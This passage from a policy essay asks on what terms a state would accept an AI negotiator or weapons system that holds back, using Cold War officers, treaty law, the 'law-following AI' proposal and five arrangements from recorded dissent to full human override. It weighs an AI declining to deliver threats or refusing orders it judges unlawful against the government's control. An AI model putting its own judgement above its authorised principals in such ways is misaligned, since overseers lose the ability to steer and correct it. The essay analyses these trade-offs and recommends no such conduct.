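- **Gambling to avoid a loss.** Most people prefer a 90 per cent chance of losing $1,000 to a certain loss of $900, although the average loss is the same. A government that is losing may fight on for the same reason, even if nobody's job is at stake.
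- **Distrust of the other side's offers.** Israeli Jews rated a peace plan written by their own government less favourably when researchers told them that Palestinians had written it.

Kahneman and Renshon give the example of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel captured from Egypt in 1967 and agreed to return in 1978. Israeli hawks argued that the territory would certainly help if there were another war. They gave too little weight to the possibility that returning it would make war less likely. Suppose that keeping the Sinai meant a 50 per cent chance of war and a 10 per cent chance of losing it, while returning the territory meant a 10 per cent chance of war and a 30 per cent chance of losing. Returning it would cut the overall risk of defeat from 5 to 3 per cent. An AI that multiplied the probabilities would recommend the concession, and officials who considered only their chances in a war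 might call the AI soft.

In *Kahneman and Renshon on Hawkish Biases*, the economist Bryan Caplan reasonably complains that Kahneman and Renshon never ask whether each bias could also produce dovish errors. They do acknowledge that people can be too optimistic about reaching a peaceful settlement, and that politicians in the 1930s were too ready to excuse Hitler's behaviour as a reaction to Germany's treatment after the First World War. They also admit that the experiments behind their list of biases did not involve conflict, and that nobody can prove that a bias caused a particular decision.

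Hanson objects more fundamentally, in *Disagreement Case Study*, that a biased belief can be useful. Salespeople do better if they believe in their product, and a nation may likewise gain from leaders who overrate its strength. This is close to the case for sending a negotiator tougher than the state itself. Kahneman and Renshon reply that even if evolution had given people the right level of aggression for small prehistoric bands, there is no reason to think that level would be right for countries with nuclear weapons. Neither side has measured how much hawkishness would serve a modern state best.

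Training officials to notice their biases would avoid handing any judgement to a machine, but the results of such training have been mixed. Harvard Magazine's *Willing to War* describes one experiment in which people who had learned about overconfidence negotiated much better. In another, teaching people about the tendency to blame others' behaviour on their character made them do it more.

An AI adviser could help if its estimates were more accurate than the officials' own, but one that simply leaned towards peace would make a dovish minister's judgement worse. Models trained on human writing may also have picked up the same biases. McDermott (2026), who studies overconfidence and similar errors among the leaders of nuclear powers, lists AI among the technologies that make misperception and miscalculation more likely.

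### The tasks that give a state most reason to object

The argument is strongest for threats that barely deter even when the other side believes them, and few companies depend on such threats. A little reluctance is enough to make a threat like Averna's fail, and no court can restrain Tolmar afterwards. The damage is greater if the dispute is over territory, where the evidence is strongest that backing down attracts new challenges.

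A government has less reason to insist on an uncompromising system for compellence. Pfundstein Chamberlain found that between 1945 and 2007 the United States carried out every compellent threat it made in a crisis if the target resisted, yet after the Cold War these threats failed more often than they succeeded. In 2003, Saddam Hussein believed the Americans would attack and still did not give in. An AI that declined to deliver such threats would put a government at a disadvantage when they would have worked, but often they would have failed.

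A nuclear power can tolerate even more doubt about whether its system would retaliate, as long as nobody is certain that it never will. Leaders may have the strongest personal reasons to reject a restrained AI when they are losing a war, which may also be when their country has the least reason to reject one.

Most diplomacy involves none of these situations. Governments negotiate over trade, climate targets, fishing quotas and visas, and Brewer treats economic, trade and climate talks as a separate field from negotiations over war and deterrence. If talks on a fishing quota fail, the fleets usually keep working under the old rules while officials try again. Restraint is then about as much of a disadvantage for a state as for a company, and a negotiator that settles a little early may be worth having. Trade talks become more like the strait crisis when one side threatens ruinous tariffs,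 so a government can't sort its tasks by ministry alone.

Governments may not distinguish between different uses of AI. In March 2026, the Trump administration published draft rules that would require every AI company working with the federal government to license its systems for "all legal purposes," according to MacCleery. The rules would also bar "partisan or ideological judgments" from those systems. A standard that grew out of a dispute over weapons and surveillance would apply equally to an AI that negotiated fishing quotas.

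## On what terms could a state accept an AI that holds back?

Governments already trust their most dangerous weapons to people who might hold back. The usual examples are three Cold War officers, and how their superiors treated them gives some idea of what a state will tolerate.

### Officers who held back

On the night of 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet submarine B-59 surfaced near Cuba to charge its batteries. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it with searchlights on, firing their cannon past the boat. According to the National Security Archive (2022), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war had begun. He ordered a dive and called for the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were only signalling. He called Savitsky back and calmed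 him, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

In the popular version, three officers had to agree to the launch and only Arkhipov refused. The Archive's account has no such vote, and some historians doubt even the simpler story. In Meduza's *Closer now than ever* (2024), Sergey Radchenko says the evidence is all oral history and not very convincing. He found nothing about the incident in files that Russia declassified in 2022, though he accepts that this proves little. In his only known public account, *Vice-Admiral Vasili Arkhipov Presentation at the Conference on the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1997), Arkhipov attacked the newspaper that had broken the story and did not describe his own part in it.

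Arkhipov's later promotion to vice admiral does not show that the navy approved of what he did. The submarine commanders left the incident out of their draft report that December, so Moscow may not have known about it. In any case, he probably acted as his government would have wished. Radchenko says the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was horrified when Fidel Castro raised the idea of a nuclear first strike, and had already cabled his commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons.

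Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre on 26 September 1983 when a computer raised an alarm for several missiles launched from the United States. He judged it false because a real attack would hardly begin with so few missiles, the satellite images showed no launch, and the system was new and unreliable. Forces News' *Man Who 'Saved The World' Dies At 77* (2017) repeats the common story that he decided not to report the alarm. In *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025), Podvig writes that the alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, and that Petrov told his superiors it was wrong.

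Experts disagree about how much depended on Petrov. Forces News quotes Bruce Blair, an American nuclear security expert, as saying that Soviet leaders who heard of an attack would have decided to retaliate. Podvig thinks that higher command centres would probably have recognised the mistake and that Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. In an article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), he still praises Petrov for insisting that the computer was wrong, since Petrov could not know what would happen if he kept quiet.

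Accounts of Petrov's treatment afterwards also differ. He said his country neither rewarded nor punished him in any meaningful way, and nobody forced him out when he retired early. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* records that he missed promotions and had to change posts. According to The Independent, military investigators reprimanded him, largely for not keeping a detailed log during the five minutes he took to decide.

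Podvig describes a less famous case from the mid-1970s, when a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. Only one obeyed. Officers at the others recognised the order as a mistake, and the Soviet Union was safer because they did not follow it.

Harold Hering fared much worse, although he never disobeyed an order. He was an American Air Force major who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam. In 1973, while training to launch nuclear missiles, he asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course and told a board of inquiry that the answer was beyond his "need to know," according to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011). It discharged him in 1975, and he became a truck driver and later a counsellor.

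A senior general claimed that Hering had always attached conditions to his willingness to turn the launch key, but Hering insisted that he would have followed the order, though with a troubled conscience. Around the same time, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly sent word that anyone who received an unusual order from President Nixon should check with him first. If the report is true, the Air Force was dismissing Hering, a major, for raising a worry that the defense secretary shared.

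Arkhipov and Petrov corrected mistakes of fact. Neither refused an order that his government had really given and still wanted carried out. Hering raised the possibility of a refusal in advance, and a government that tests an AI system before buying it is in the same position as Hering's instructors. It may learn that the system would sometimes hold back while it is still peacetime and the system is easy to replace. These cases are also famous partly because restraint did no harm, and a case in which an officer held fire and lost a battle would make restraint less appealing.

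### What an envoy can give away

Arkhipov, Petrov and Hering all dealt with weapons. Averna's system also negotiated, and states have much more experience limiting what a negotiator can concede. They give envoys instructions and usually require *ratification*, a later step in which the state confirms that it accepts a treaty.

These limits let a government accept a good agreement and still punish the envoy who negotiated it. In 1847 President James Polk recalled Nicholas Trist, his negotiator in Mexico, but Trist stayed and signed a peace treaty in February 1848. Polk dismissed him and sent the treaty to the Senate, which approved it.

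The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out who can act for a state in making treaties. Under article 7 (UNHCR copy), heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can do so because of their office. An ambassador's office only allows them to adopt the text of a treaty with the host country. Other people normally need a document called *full powers*, unless the states' practice or other circumstances show that the states meant to do without one. Under article 8 (AALCO copy), an act by someone without authority has no legal effect unless the state later confirms it.

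Article 47 covers an envoy who has authority but breaks a specific restriction on it. The state cannot use the breach to get out of the treaty unless it told the other negotiating states about the restriction before the envoy gave consent. Keeping a minimum secret helps a state bargain, but it gives the state little legal protection if the envoy accepts less.

All these articles are about people, so it is unclear how they would apply to Averna's system. Tolmar could argue that the system was only a means of communication, like a letter, and that its words were the Avernan government's own. A Canadian tribunal took a similar view in 2024 when it held Air Canada responsible for wrong information its chatbot had given a customer. Averna could reply that no official had approved the words, but that would be a weak reply if Averna had put the system in charge of the talks and Tolmar had relied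 on that.

Wednesday's offer of joint pilotage would probably not bind Averna even on Tolmar's reading, because an offer made during talks is not consent to a treaty. There is still some risk, because a state can also bind itself with a one-sided promise. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to Greenland, and in 1933 an international court ruled that his statement bound Norway. A report to the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, covers who can make such promises and whether a state can later confirm an unauthorised one.

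Averna could remove most of the legal risk by telling Tolmar before the talks that nothing the system offers is binding until a minister signs it. But this would not undo all the damage from an early concession, because Tolmar would still know that Averna's negotiator considered joint pilotage acceptable. To prevent that, a minister has to see the offer before Tolmar does.

### Refusals that the law already requires

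No government can openly demand an agent that obeys every order, because international law requires some refusals. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, a soldier cannot defend a war crime by citing a superior's order if that order was manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity are always manifestly unlawful. American military law presumes that an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal, such as an order to commit a crime. These rules apply to an order to shoot prisoners, but they give a soldier no general right to refuse a risky or foolish operation.

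The law on threats is broader but vaguer. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat of force as well as its use. In a 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, said that if using force in given circumstances would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to use it in those circumstances is an unlawful threat. A state may therefore threaten to defend itself, as long as the defence it threatens would be necessary and proportionate.

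The court found that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally break the law of armed conflict. But it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this part of the opinion, which passed on the president's casting vote. An AI trained to follow the opinion would get no clear answer on whether the threat that nuclear deterrence depends on is lawful.

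Monday's threat to fire on a boarding party is also hard to classify. Averna would call it self-defence. Tolmar would say that its patrols were policing its own waters and that a tanker bound for Averna may not be an Avernan ship. Even if Averna had a right to defend the tanker, killing a boarding party might be disproportionate if nobody on the tanker was in danger. A careful lawyer might advise against the threat, but few would call it manifestly unlawful.

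An unlawful threat can also be useless to the state that makes it. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, which AALCO also reproduces, voids any treaty obtained through a threat or use of force that violated the UN Charter. If Averna forced Tolmar to give up its patrols by threatening to bombard its capital, Tolmar could later claim the agreement was never valid. States rarely escape treaties this way, but a negotiator that warned the minister of the danger would serve Averna's interests.

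In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should design AI agents to refuse to break a broad set of laws, including the core of constitutional and criminal law. They worry about "AI henchmen," agents that are loyal to their principals but willing to break the law for them. They also argue that the law should place duties directly on the agents, which would not require granting them rights. The need for law-following agents is greatest in government, because a leader who wants to do something illegal usually needs many people to cooperate, and obedient machines could replace them.

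This proposal gives a supplier a better answer to the Pentagon's complaint about private companies making policy. Legislatures and courts made the rules the system would follow, so the supplier is not imposing its own morality. The system could also deliver the harshest lawful threat without reluctance, because it wouldn't have to care about peace.

The main difficulty is deciding who interprets the law. If the model does, software may overrule the government's attorney general on a question that divides judges. If the model always accepts the view of the government's lawyers, a lawless leader needs only to appoint obliging lawyers. The soldier's rule is a compromise: the model presumes that an order is lawful and refuses only when it is manifestly unlawful. This would stop a massacre but would do little about most reckless threats.

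Another objection is that a system without discretion could fail in an emergency. People rarely follow every law exactly, and officials use discretion when strict compliance would be absurd. It also matters which laws the system follows. American courts do not generally enforce article 2(4) of the UN Charter against the president, so a US government might accept a model that obeyed American criminal law but reject one that applied the Charter.

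### Five possible arrangements

An AI that holds back is not disloyal if the state chose that restraint. The table compares five ways a state could make this choice, including whether each fits the Pentagon's "any lawful use" standard and the American policy on steerability.

| Arrangement | What the state gives up | How an opponent could exploit it | "Any lawful use" | Steerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
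| Advice with recorded dissent | Some secrecy | Steal or leak the record | Fits | Fits |
| Refusal of unlawful threats only | Illegal threats, and some say over what is illegal | Dispute the law, or act where it is unclear | Fits if the government's view of the law prevails | Conflicts if officials cannot change the refusal |
| Pause for human confirmation before escalation | Speed | Act before officials can answer | Fits if the state sets the pause | Fits |
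| Full human override | The power to tie its own hands | Put pressure on the officials | Fits | Fits best |
| Restraint on both sides, with verification | The gains from a tougher agent | Cheat | Fits if the state agreed to it | Limited by the agreement |

### Advice with recorded dissent

Under this arrangement, Averna's system would draft the threat on Monday as the minister asked, attach its objections and keep a copy. It would also have to list the harsh options it advised against, rather than quietly leaving them out.

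Governments already accept dissent of this kind from people, though they sometimes punish it. The US State Department has had a formal Dissent Channel since 1971. In April of that year, Archer Blood, the American consul general in Dhaka, forwarded a telegram in which his staff condemned their government's silence about killings by the Pakistani army. The Nixon administration removed him from the post. An AI has no career to lose, but its supplier has a contract to lose, and a government that disliked the AI's objections could ask for a model that raised fewer.

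The record of objections to a threat could embarrass a minister at a later inquiry. It would also interest Tolmar's spies, as evidence that the threat might be a bluff. These drawbacks are small compared with those of the other arrangements, and the government still makes every decision. Often, however, the minister will read the objections and send the threat anyway, leaving the risk of war unchanged.

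### Refusal of unlawful threats only

In its narrowest form, the law-following proposal would have the system refuse only manifestly unlawful threats. Averna would then lose very little bargaining power, since the minister could still deliver those threats in person. It would lose more if the system refused whenever the law was in doubt, because many threats fall into that category.

Tolmar could exploit a system that weighed legal arguments for itself. It could send maps, old treaties and expert opinions supporting its claim to the strait, to try to convince the system that the threat was illegal. A human ambassador would recognise this as advocacy and leave the question to the lawyers at home. The system should do the same and take its facts about the strait from its own government.

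An "any lawful use" clause leaves room for an AI to refuse threats it considers manifestly unlawful. Steerability, meaning officials' ability to change how the system behaves, is a bigger problem. Suppose Averna's attorney general approves a threat that the system refuses to make on those grounds. If officials can switch off the refusal, it doesn't protect anyone from a lawless government. If they can't, the government must accept the refusal even though its own attorney general approved the threat. A state that wants the protection would have to let somebody outside the chain of command, such as a court, control the setting.

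### A pause for human confirmation

The system could talk, patrol and block boats on its own but ask an official before escalating. The great powers have made similar promises about nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union accepted a delay in practice. Podvig explains that Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. Leaders first had to issue a preliminary command, which made a launch possible without ordering one. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack.

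The Soviet Union could wait because it could lose most of its weapons and still retaliate. According to one Soviet document, the military expected to keep only about 15 per cent of its mobile missile launchers after an attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

Averna has less room for delay, because its threat is small and a boarding may take only minutes. In the earlier example, the drones had to fire at least 83 per cent of the time to deter Tolmar. Suppose the ministers would confirm the order 95 per cent of the time, but the system could reach them quickly enough in only 80 per cent of cases. If the drones hold fire when nobody answers, they fire only 76 per cent of the time, which is too rarely to deter Tolmar. If they fire when nobody answers, they fire 96 per cent of the time, which is enough. But in one case in five no human has made the decision,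 and Tolmar could cause a war by jamming Averna's radios.

It would be safer to let the drones block a boarding without confirmation and require it only before they fire. Averna could also keep a minister on call during a crisis.

A pause helps only if the official uses it to think. Digital Watch reports that at the Harvard project's session in India, Robyn Scott, who runs a company that trains public servants, warned of people "sleeping at the wheel" once an AI system has become very accurate. An official who had approved a hundred sensible requests might approve the next one without reading it. Petrov questioned his computer's warning, but it helped that he knew the computer was unreliable.

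### Full human override

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, published in September 2026 for the company's own models, comes close to this arrangement. It ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks. Models must accept shutdown, and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but intends a revised version to guide development from 2027.

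Like NATO's principle of governability, the code would help Averna's government more with a system that was too aggressive than with one that held back. A model that fails a task because of a rule, which may be the supplier's, is in fact obeying the code. To satisfy a government, an override would have to let an authorised official make the system act as well as stop it.

A state could still accept restraint as the default setting. Averna's system might decline to threaten Tolmar until a named minister changed the setting, gave a reason and signed for it. This would take only a minute, but somebody would have to choose the harsh policy and answer for it. Officials who were tired or undecided would often leave the setting alone.

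The arrangement fits steerability better than any other, and a government could accept it without trusting the supplier's values. But the system would be only as restrained as the person in charge. It also raises Hering's question in a new form, because the system can check that an order carries the right codes, but the codes don't prove that the minister who sent it is sober or acting within the law.

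Averna would also lose the bargaining advantage of an agent that nobody can persuade to soften its position, because Tolmar could try to persuade the ministers instead. Most governments would probably accept this loss, because few have been willing to give up control over their own decisions.

### Restraint on both sides

Mutual restraint would suit both states only if each could check that the other had not secretly switched to a tougher negotiator. *Automatic Diplomatic* (2023), an essay on AI in diplomacy between great powers, suggests a way to check, based on Meta's Cicero, an AI that played the board game Diplomacy. Cicero played at a human level, and it stayed largely honest because its developers had penalised it for acting against its stated intentions. States could agree to build a similar mechanism into their diplomatic systems, and an international agency could oversee regular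 inspections. Cryptographic methods might let a state prove that its system followed the rule without revealing everything else about it.

The proposal covers honesty, which is easier to check than restraint because an inspector can compare what a system said with what it then did. To check restraint, an inspector has to know how the system would behave in a crisis that hasn't happened, and current models behave very differently when the instructions change. Tolmar could also show the inspectors one system and use another. The second system would be easier to hide than a missile silo because a copy of a model fits on a few disks.

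Rules about visible behaviour would be easier to enforce, because each side could see a violation for itself without inspecting the other's software. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep clear of each other and not simulate attacks on each other's ships. Averna and Tolmar could agree that no armed drone would come within a mile of a patrol boat, and that no patrol would board a tanker without an hour's notice by radio.

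An agreement like this is compatible with "any lawful use" because the state, not its supplier, has chosen the limit. It deliberately reduces each government's control over its own AI, because neither could rely on a promise that the other could cancel in secret. A government might still refuse if it thought it was ahead in AI and expected its tougher negotiator to win. The weaker side would be more willing to sign but would have less to offer in return.

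### Would anyone trust a known dove?

A restrained AI would also have to persuade the people it advised. In 1972 President Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, visited China and began to repair relations with its communist government. Americans often say that only Nixon could have done it, because nobody could accuse him of being soft.

Mattes and Weeks (2019) tested this idea with a series of survey experiments in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*. They varied whether a president had a reputation as a hawk or a dove and whether the president tried to improve relations with a foreign enemy, and measured the public's reaction. Hawks were better placed than doves to make peace. Respondents had more confidence in a conciliatory policy when a hawk pursued it, and they tended to see a hawk who made peace as a moderate. Hawks kept this advantage whether the attempt succeeded or failed.

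The experiments were about presidents and voters, so they are only indirect evidence about how ministers would treat software. But the effect on confidence should apply to any adviser, because advice is more informative when it goes against the adviser's known leanings. Suppose compromise is the right policy half the time. A dovish adviser recommends it in 95 per cent of the cases where it is right and 60 per cent of those where it is wrong. The figures are 80 and 20 per cent for a balanced adviser, and 40 and 5 per cent for a hawkish one.

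| Adviser | Chance that compromise is right when the adviser recommends it | Chance that compromise is wrong when the adviser opposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Dovish | 61% | 89% |
| Balanced | 80% | 80% |
| Hawkish | 89% | 61% |

An AI known to be restrained would therefore be least convincing when it recommended a concession, which is when its designers would most want officials to listen. Averna's ministers might reasonably dismiss its argument for joint pilotage as typical of the model, but they should take its advice very seriously if it told them to fire.

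A minister who wanted to compromise would get more political cover from a model with a reputation for toughness than from one that always recommends peace, because the minister could tell parliament that even a hawkish system had recommended compromise. A supplier that wants its model to prevent wars may therefore do better to make it accurate than gentle, and to publish cases in which it recommended standing firm.

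A government's reputation also matters. If the results carry over, a hawkish leader could adopt a restrained AI with less political damage than a dovish leader, because voters would be less likely to see the choice as weakness. The Trump administration, which blacklisted Anthropic for setting limits on Claude, might find it easier than a more dovish successor to sign an agreement with China limiting what both countries' AI negotiators could threaten.
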